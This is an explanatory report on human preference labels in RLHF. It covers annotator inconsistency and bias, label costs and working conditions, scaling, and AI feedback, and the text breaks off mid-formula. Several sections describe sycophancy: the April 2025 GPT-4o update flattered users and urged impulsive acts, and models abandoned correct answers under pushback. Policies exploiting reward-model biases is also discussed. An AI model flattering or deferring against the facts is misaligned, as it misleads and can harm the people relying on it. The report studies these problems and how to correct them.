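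PluriHarms compared three pairs of differently worded prompts that its researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between these two versions, so annotators may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. The test used only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which were equivalent and which should count as more harmful. In a follow-up survey, two of 15 people changed a rating by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

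Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators, whose ratings varied less by this measure, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated majority votes on harm among five annotators, removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports that 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

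This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result, but it does not show that the removed annotators were wrong. One theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them may look inconsistent. Removing the more lenient half of any group would also shift the outcome of some close votes toward the stricter rating. The researchers did not train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve such models.

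Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the annotators' inconsistency, so they would be little help to developers trying to recruit more consistent people. Inconsistency varied gradually across the whole group, with no small set of bad annotators to exclude.

### When experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently experts rate chatbot answers about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together, then rated 360 answers on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

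The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Low values don't always mean large disagreements, because the measure also falls when all the answers are about equally good. On average, ratings were about half a point from the mean of the three ratings. Ratings differed most for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.60 points) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60), and least for answers about ADHD (0.46).

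Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different principles. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another gave more weight to whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third to cultural context. They disagreed most about whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a high rating only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, and rated 332 of the 360 answers at 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither standard.

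Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement comes from professional values and that better measurement would not remove it. Their evidence is strong for these three people, but three are too few to show how common each approach is. Part of the conflict also seems to come from an unclear instruction. If the scale had asked whether the answer contained an explicit reminder, the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed. They would still have disagreed about whether it should contain one, but the developer should decide that, and averaging their ratings hides the need to decide.

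Annotators may also accept several answers to the same prompt. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people who could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people had more than one accepted answer in common. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

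The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are more informative, because some explain the local circumstances that made an answer acceptable. The study does show that forcing a choice between two answers can create conflict between people who would have been happy with either.

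### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Repeated questions | Noise model | Range of scores | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Reveal them | Corrects for them if they are random | Treats them as disagreement | Doesn't help |
| Unclear instructions | Miss them if each person's reading is consistent | Doesn't help | Flags the conflict but not the cause | Preserves the misunderstanding |
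| Different values | Show whether they are stable | Treats them as errors | Flags the conflict but not who holds which view | Helps if users can receive different answers |
| No opinion | Reveal it if the answers vary | Helps only if the answers are random | Treats it as disagreement | Learns preferences that don't exist |

Repeating questions is a sensible first step because it helps a developer choose among the other remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which gives only a rough estimate of each person's consistency. Someone who is consistent 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 18 repeats. Interviews can reveal that annotators interpret the instructions differently.

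A noise model can give less weight to unreliable annotators, but this may also change whose values shape the reward. In PluriHarms, giving more weight to consistent annotators would make the reward stricter about harm. A developer might want that, but it would not be a purely technical correction.

Personalisation avoids having to choose one answer for everyone. In the example with sixty and forty annotators, giving each group its favourite answer produces an average value of 4.6, compared with 4.0 if everyone gets B and 0.6 if everyone gets A. The best test so far with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 of PRISM's participants back after two years. Each of them talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM labels, a version personalised by training, and one that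 received a written description of the user.

The version personalised by training learns a short list of numbers for each person, $e_u$, and reads it before every prompt. Its loss combines two copies of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(e_0)$$

The first uses the person's own numbers, and the second uses a generic set, $e_0$, which the model also uses for new users. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Each person's numbers are a mixture of patterns that the model learns from everyone, so people with few labels can benefit from other people's labels.

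Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM labels to the standard model and to the one with a written description. But the personalised version was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's labels, so knowing whose feedback it was added little.

There are several possible reasons. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, and people's tastes may have changed in two years. A model trained on pooled labels can also adapt to the prompt, which often shows what kind of answer the user wants. If many ratings were as unstable as the greeting scores, there may have been little to personalise. Kirk and colleagues also found that training on these preferences made the models more sycophantic, a shared bias that individual profiles don't remove.

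Personalisation is also unsuitable for decisions that affect other people. Two users can receive answers of different lengths, but a chatbot should not help one of them sabotage a reactor because that person rated such requests as harmless. In these cases, the developer has to choose one rule for all users and write it into the annotators' instructions, so that they only need to judge whether an answer follows the rule.

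## Can annotator bias be corrected?

Developers can correct some annotator biases, but only if they can check the labels against a different kind of evidence. A preference for long answers is fairly easy to correct because developers can measure length. A preference for flattery or misplaced confidence is harder to correct because someone has to know whether the answer is right. When groups of annotators judge by different standards, developers have to decide whose standard to use.

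Bias here means an error that annotators share. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and each annotator's rating is off by about 2 points in a random direction. The average of 100 ratings will typically be off by only 0.2. But if confident wording adds a point to everyone's rating, the average settles near 7, and 10,000 more ratings would make the developer more certain of that number without bringing it closer to 6.

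### How a small tilt grows

Training can turn a slight preference shared by annotators into a strong tendency in the policy. For example, a policy can agree with a user's false belief or correct it. If annotators choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the reward model scores it about 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, a policy that starts out agreeing half the time should then agree 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.05$.

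Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. If the starting policy agrees with a share $p$ of false claims, the best policy's share differs from it by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small if the starting policy almost never agrees. With the same score gap and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that agrees 1% of the time ends up at 7%, so a model that reliably corrects users before this training is much harder to spoil.

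Training can make a policy agree more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 1. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy agrees 45% of the time, down from 50% before training. At $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees more than 99.9% of the time, nearly always with the charming answer. A developer who tested only a lightly trained policy would conclude that training reduced agreement.

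### Length, formatting and confidence

The annotators in the summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues favoured longer summaries, and LMArena's voters favoured headings, lists and bold text.

A developer can control for length by giving it a separate term when fitting the reward model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \gamma\,(\ell_1 - \ell_2)\big)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the word counts and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of each extra word. The policy then trains on $r$ alone. If two answers are equally good but annotators prefer the one with 100 extra words 60% of the time, the length term accounts for the whole difference and $r$ gives both the same score.

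Correcting for length works well if the extra words are padding. If longer answers are also more complete, the correction may remove credit for useful detail. The policy can also still exploit every other surface cue, which may be why correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation in tests of DPO and similar methods.

Confidence is harder to control for, because a confident tone is only a problem when it is unjustified. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the answer sounded authoritative. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while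 the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, but this alone doesn't show that people reward confidence, since better answers may naturally sound more confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers changed the tone deliberately, although they also designed the experiment and counted the errors. The models are now very old, but the bias comes from the readers. HH-RLHF's annotators also tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected, though some of those rejections may have been justified, because deflecting a reasonable question is a fault.

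Asking annotators to rate accuracy separately does not solve the problem. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge truth in absolute terms. Annotators still marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people's first overall impression affects their other judgements.

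Even the errors that annotators notice may have little effect on the label. When a second group gave 900 answers an overall score, refusing a request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on those scores would therefore penalize refusals more than factual errors.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using precise instructions and trained, well-motivated annotators, but they did not test either. Stiennon and colleagues instructed their annotators closely, and the annotators agreed well with the researchers, but that doesn't show that they became better at noticing confident mistakes. A simple penalty on confident wording would be a poor substitute because it would also lower the scores of correct answers that sound confident.

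### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the best-documented of these biases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found, in existing preference data, that annotators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

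Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all the answers with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Overall, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The 30% to 40% figure may not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to agree or disagree instead of letting it answer freely.

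Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators favour agreement. An annotator may find a supportive answer more pleasant even if she knows the user is wrong, or she may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so they conjecture that such labels produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators. Using independent annotators would not require new algorithms, but Shapira and colleagues did not test whether it reduces sycophancy.

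### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of label, because users rate answers to their own prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was trained partly on these ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

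OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user ratings as one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 1.0 higher. Raising the weight on user ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 then turns a 0.1 lead for the honest answer into a 0.1 lead for the flattering one.

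OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time. The case is therefore good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The testing failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. The results looked good, as expected if users like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

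OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more weight and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when people later regret following bad advice, but it will help less when they never find out the advice was bad.

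### Sycophancy that starts before preference training

Even perfect preference labels would not remove all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training, from *base models*, which have had only general pretraining, to released chatbots. They added a wrong claim to multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly without the claim.

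A test for sycophancy can measure separately how firmly a model holds its answer and how far a user's claim moves it. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, its lead is $\log(0.6/0.2)$, or about 1.1. A claim that reduces the lead by 1.5 changes the answer. Further training usually makes the lead much larger. At 98% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6, so a claim that reduces it by 3 has twice the influence but leaves the answer unchanged. A developer who counts only changed answers would call the model with the larger lead less sycophantic, although it may just hold its answers more firmly, which also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

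Every base model already moved towards the user's claim, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Preference labels can't have caused this. But when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers, whereas released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

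This sycophancy appeared as soon as the models had trained on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. The example answers may be part of the cause, since developers often take them from chatbots already trained on human feedback. The main tests covered models with seven or eight billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. But the Tülu 3 result shows that preference training doesn't always make models more sycophantic.

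### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\{0,\ \beta \log(m_1/m_0)\}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example with a 55% preference for agreement, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage. They prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible while keeping the policy no more sycophantic than it was before.

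To apply the penalty, a developer must know when the user is wrong and recognise agreement, including when a policy agrees by leaving out an objection. A policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also only prevents deference from increasing, so it would preserve the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy in the answers a reward model selected.

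*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking "which response is better?" combines many considerations into one choice, and agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality. This is right about collecting more labels of the same kind, but it seems too strong as a claim about all comparisons, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored correction above agreement on most prompts.

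The choice of answers to compare may also matter. Suppose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake wins 60% of its comparisons with nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% against the tenth, which explains the mistake clearly and kindly. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it about 0.1 below the corrections' average score. A few excellent corrections might therefore offset many mild preferences for agreement.

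### Who the annotators are

Annotators can also share a bias because they belong to the same social group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in the average rating.

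The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and using White participants' feedback instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

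These comparisons are between groups at opposite ends, so correcting a moderate imbalance would probably have a smaller effect. If the effect of gender is proportional, moving from a pool of only men to an equal mix would lower toxicity by less than two points. Agreement within each group was also low, so a quota for women or conservatives doesn't capture a single shared view.

The way the researchers recorded and combined ratings made a bigger difference than who gave them:

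| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −24.2 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −22.5 |
| Two-point scale, without neutral ratings | −19.8 |
| Average rating for each answer | −22.9 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −15.8 |
| First rater only | −14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −3.9 |

Requiring full agreement may have done poorly because it left too little data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The gap between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both methods reduce each answer's ratings to one. A strong objection from a minority can change the average, but a majority vote discards it.

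Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support keeping every rating, at least on this scale of toxicity. But none of the experiments compared a mixed pool with a narrow one, so they don't show that a more representative pool produces a safer model. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of toxicity and emotional awareness. Feedback from Black participants led to lower scores for emotional awareness, but this may be because their understanding of the term differed from the judging model's standard.

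A representative pool of annotators also achieves little if the developer then keeps only one answer per prompt. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third of the three answers to each prompt came first on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority of annotators found it acceptable on 73. The other two answers did only slightly better, with majority acceptance on 79 and 80 prompts.

### Training people to fit the algorithm

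Some errors in a learned reward happen because annotators answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin, and earns 50 for reaching its destination.

Suppose a vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin. In one clip, it makes three moves away from its destination and collects two coins, scoring −1. In another, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects no coins, scoring −3. An annotator who judges by *partial return*, the points earned within the clip, should choose the first. But the first clip leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination than the second does, so its route is four points worse in total. An annotator who judges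 by *regret*, the points lost through poor decisions, should choose the second. If the algorithm assumes that annotators judge by partial return, it may misinterpret this sensible choice as a dislike of coins, and more labels would reinforce the mistake.

The researchers tried to make people's choices match the assumed rule. They showed some participants the relevant number for each clip, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret.

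| Intervention | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret | Learned reward led to better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Yes | Yes | Both rules |
| Teaching the rule | Yes | Yes | Regret only; worse for partial return |
| Teaching the rule, then using a different game | Yes | No | Both rules |
| Changing the question | Slightly | No clear effect | Both rules |

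Showing annotators the number is impractical because it requires knowing the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn. The other interventions could work in practice, but they were tested on only nine or ten people per group. Learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out. In a version of the game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" clearly moved choices towards the regret rule, although the researchers had designed it to encourage a different one.

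Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. That is a fair description of this experiment, because the researchers told participants what every coin and move was worth. But because those values were assigned, the experiment can't show whether such training would change people's own values. Teaching an annotator to judge the decision and ignore luck is like clarifying a survey question, but teaching her to prefer a blunt answer to a comforting one would change what the label measures.

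The results also give a practical reason to be wary of making annotators conform to a rule. People who learned the partial-return rule followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse play. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, which can leave the true reward ambiguous. In the different game, people with no special training already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. Changing the algorithm's assumption may often be better than training the annotators, although regret is harder to compute. The choice between these rules matters much less for chatbots that give a single answer, so the method is more promising for robots and long tasks.

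### Which corrections need a value judgement

When annotators miss a factual error, correcting it requires evidence, which experts are usually better placed to provide. Clearer instructions can also remove misunderstandings without deciding whose values are right, but they may not remove every disagreement. Ali and colleagues gave every participant definitions of toxicity and emotional awareness, and the groups still judged differently.

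A developer who changes the makeup of the annotator pool is deciding whose judgement counts. This is true even if the aim is to match the general population, because a chatbot's users, the people its answers affect and the citizens of a country are different populations. Relabelling also involves deciding whose judgement counts. For example, Movva and colleagues reversed LMArena votes because they judged that the voters were wrong to favour unsafe answers.

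Correcting sycophancy can require judgements about values as well as facts. If a user gets a date wrong, a developer can check the date and penalise the model for agreeing. If a user wants encouragement to leave a job, there may be no correct answer to check against. OpenAI's decision to overrule the users who had liked its update is easy to defend where the model was urging people to act on impulse. It is harder to say how much warmth a developer should remove when users enjoy it and the model has the facts right.

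## What human labels cost, and what can replace them

Training annotators and checking their work add to the cost of human feedback, and labels are getting more expensive because developers increasingly want specialists' judgement. Pay ranges from about $15 an hour for ordinary work to $400 for some lawyers. Adding more labels of the same kind brings smaller and smaller gains, though more careful labels can still make a clear difference. AI feedback, written rubrics and automatic checks can replace most of the hours people spend judging answers. People still have to decide what to reward, and each substitute works well only on some tasks.

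### What an hour of judgement costs

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour. The sample is small and the union has an interest in the result, so the exact figure is uncertain. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% were paid for such waiting. For someone with the median 29 paid hours a week, eight additional unpaid hours would reduce $15 an hour to less than $12.

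Advertised pay is higher. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Rates also vary a lot within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that in law, medicine and finance, one platform advertised $300 an hour and another $24, although the jobs may differ in difficulty.

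The price of a label depends on the hourly rate and how long the label takes. The times in this table are illustrative, and the costs exclude recruiting platform fees.

| Annotator | Hourly pay | Time per label | Pay per label | Pay for 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data worker at the survey median | $15 | 1 minute | $0.25 | $5,000 |
| Annotator at the median advertised rate | $50 | 5 minutes | $4.17 | $83,000 |
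| Civil rights lawyer | $400 | 30 minutes | $200 | $4 million |

The lawyer's label costs 800 times as much as the data worker's, and the longer reading time accounts for slightly more of the difference than the higher rate.

Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to produce training data, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). This averages about $133 a day per contractor, less than three hours' pay at the median advertised rate, so many probably work part-time or earn less than advertised. Only some of the money pays for comparisons, because contractors also write example answers and marking criteria.

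Leading developers publish little about how many labels they buy. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting this data the most opaque part of training after pretraining. In his example of a $500,000 contract, the developer throws out much of the first batches while it works out what to ask for. Discarding a fifth of the labels would raise the price of each remaining label by a quarter. Lambert adds that suppliers favour customers with large budgets, and that few teams have time to make full use of the data they buy.

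### Specialists and their working conditions

Most annotators can tell a clear answer from a confusing one, but they can't judge whether a financial analysis is sound. According to 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), chatbots trained on ordinary ratings became good at sounding clever but were too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception because software can test whether code runs. For other kinds of work, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what a good result looks like.

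A writer in the article who uses the name Katya lost her marketing work to automation and found a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. Managers didn't say whose model the work was for or how the client would use it. The project paused after two days and then ended without warning.

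Her next project started on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. She rated conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, and many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. An annotator who doesn't know what the client wants has to guess whether a chatbot should correct a learner's every mistake or keep the conversation going. Two careful people could easily guess differently and give conflicting labels.

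Katya's experience doesn't seem unusual. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) quotes a report by the journalist Josh Dzieza in which workers ask how long the evening's tasks will last, to find out whether they can sleep. When nobody answers, they exchange tips on staying awake. Even the best-paid annotators have little security, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. Among workers on projects that give an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey relied on workers' own reports and didn't measure errors in their labels, but tired, rushed and poorly informed people are likely to make more errors.

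Rushing annotators can also raise the total cost of labeling. At $15 an hour, a one-minute label costs 25 cents. If annotators get a quarter of their labels wrong at random, the developer needs four to five times as many to be equally sure which answer is better, and so spends at least $1 for what would otherwise cost 25 cents. Paying an annotator to spend four minutes on one label would also cost $1, and would be a better use of the money if the extra time removed most of the mistakes.

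### Do more labels keep helping?

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) reported discouraging early results on scaling RLHF. They trained more than 20 models, ranging from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. As policy training continued, the reward kept rising, but scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

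Most of these results concern prompts and computing power, so we can learn little from them about human labels. The researchers added prompts and answers to policy training but kept the same imperfect reward model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance even fell when the share of newly collected data in use rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, possibly because good prompts are scarce.

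Hou and colleagues found that more training data improved the reward model. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. But the labels in that test recorded whether a solution was correct, which is much less ambiguous than a preference. On a test of general chat quality, policies trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with a 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model had learned more of the noise in people's preferences.

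Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used a much larger source of human judgements, votes on public forums. They made 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them in three ways:

- On answers with deliberate flaws, such as inserted errors or polished text that missed the point, every size of model kept improving as the data grew.
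- On questions with a correct answer, the larger models improved steadily on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On matters of taste, more data brought no consistent improvement at any size.

The last result is ambiguous because style had less effect on the models' judgments as training continued, while some of the tests of taste favored longer or more elaborate answers. A reward model could therefore get better at judging content without scoring higher on those tests.

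The source of the votes mattered too. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a reward model trained on StackExchange predicted chatbot users' preferences 62.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for one trained on Reddit. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did just as well, at 62.9%. Wang and colleagues then trained their large reward models further on ordinary preference labels. The earlier training on votes helped most when there were few of these labels, so free votes can replace some of the labels a developer would otherwise buy.

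Poor labels can be almost worthless, however many there are. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs, most of them labeled by models. In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, good dataset did not improve the reward model. After the researchers filtered and corrected the data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

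The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that spending on labels has diminishing returns. If the best achievable improvement grows in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.41, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by another 0.36. At $1 a label, the first increase costs $9,000 and the second $90,000, so each dollar spent on the second buys about an eleventh as much improvement. The same trend appeared when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

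This rule applies to adding more labels of the same kind. A developer can also pay for better labels or choose more informative questions, as Asghari and colleagues did when they matched the results of 200,000 simulated labels using fewer than 20,000.

### Asking a model to judge

In the simplest form of AI feedback, a language model takes the annotator's place in the usual pipeline:

1. The developer gives the judging model a prompt, two answers and instructions such as "choose the more accurate summary".
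2. The judge's probabilities for "first" and "second" become the label. Many judges favour one position, so the developer swaps the answers and averages the two results. If the judge gives an answer 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70%.
3. The labels train a reward model, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores as in ordinary RLHF.

The developer can reduce random variation by asking a judge the same question several times or by combining different judges, and Liu and colleagues did both. Neither method removes a bias that all the judges share.

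People write the instructions for an AI judge and choose which model to use, ideally after comparing its choices with human labels. The judge has usually learned from human text and preferences too, as most chatbots have. AI feedback is therefore partly a way to reuse old human judgements on new answers. It works less well when the new answers raise questions that the old judgements didn't cover.

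### Giving the judge written principles

Constitutional AI, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses a written list of principles in two stages. In the first stage, a chatbot answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list and rewrites the answer, and it may repeat this several times. Finally, the chatbot learns to imitate the rewritten answers.

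In the second stage, the improved chatbot writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle. These choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues combined about 183,000 AI comparisons on harmlessness with about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, so their system still needed a lot of human labels.

For harmlessness, people influence the labels mainly through how they word the principles. Nobody reviews each case, so a principle that sounds sensible may produce bad labels in situations its writers didn't consider. For example, a rule against medical risk might lead the judge to prefer a refusal when a user asks for the safe dose of a common painkiller. People can find such mistakes by checking a sample of the judge's choices, which takes much less time than labelling every case themselves.

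### Scoring against a rubric

A general principle such as "be accurate" doesn't help much in deciding whether a contract review is complete. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one particular task. An expert writes the request and the criteria and decides how many points each is worth. A judging model then checks the policy's answer against every criterion. A typical reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

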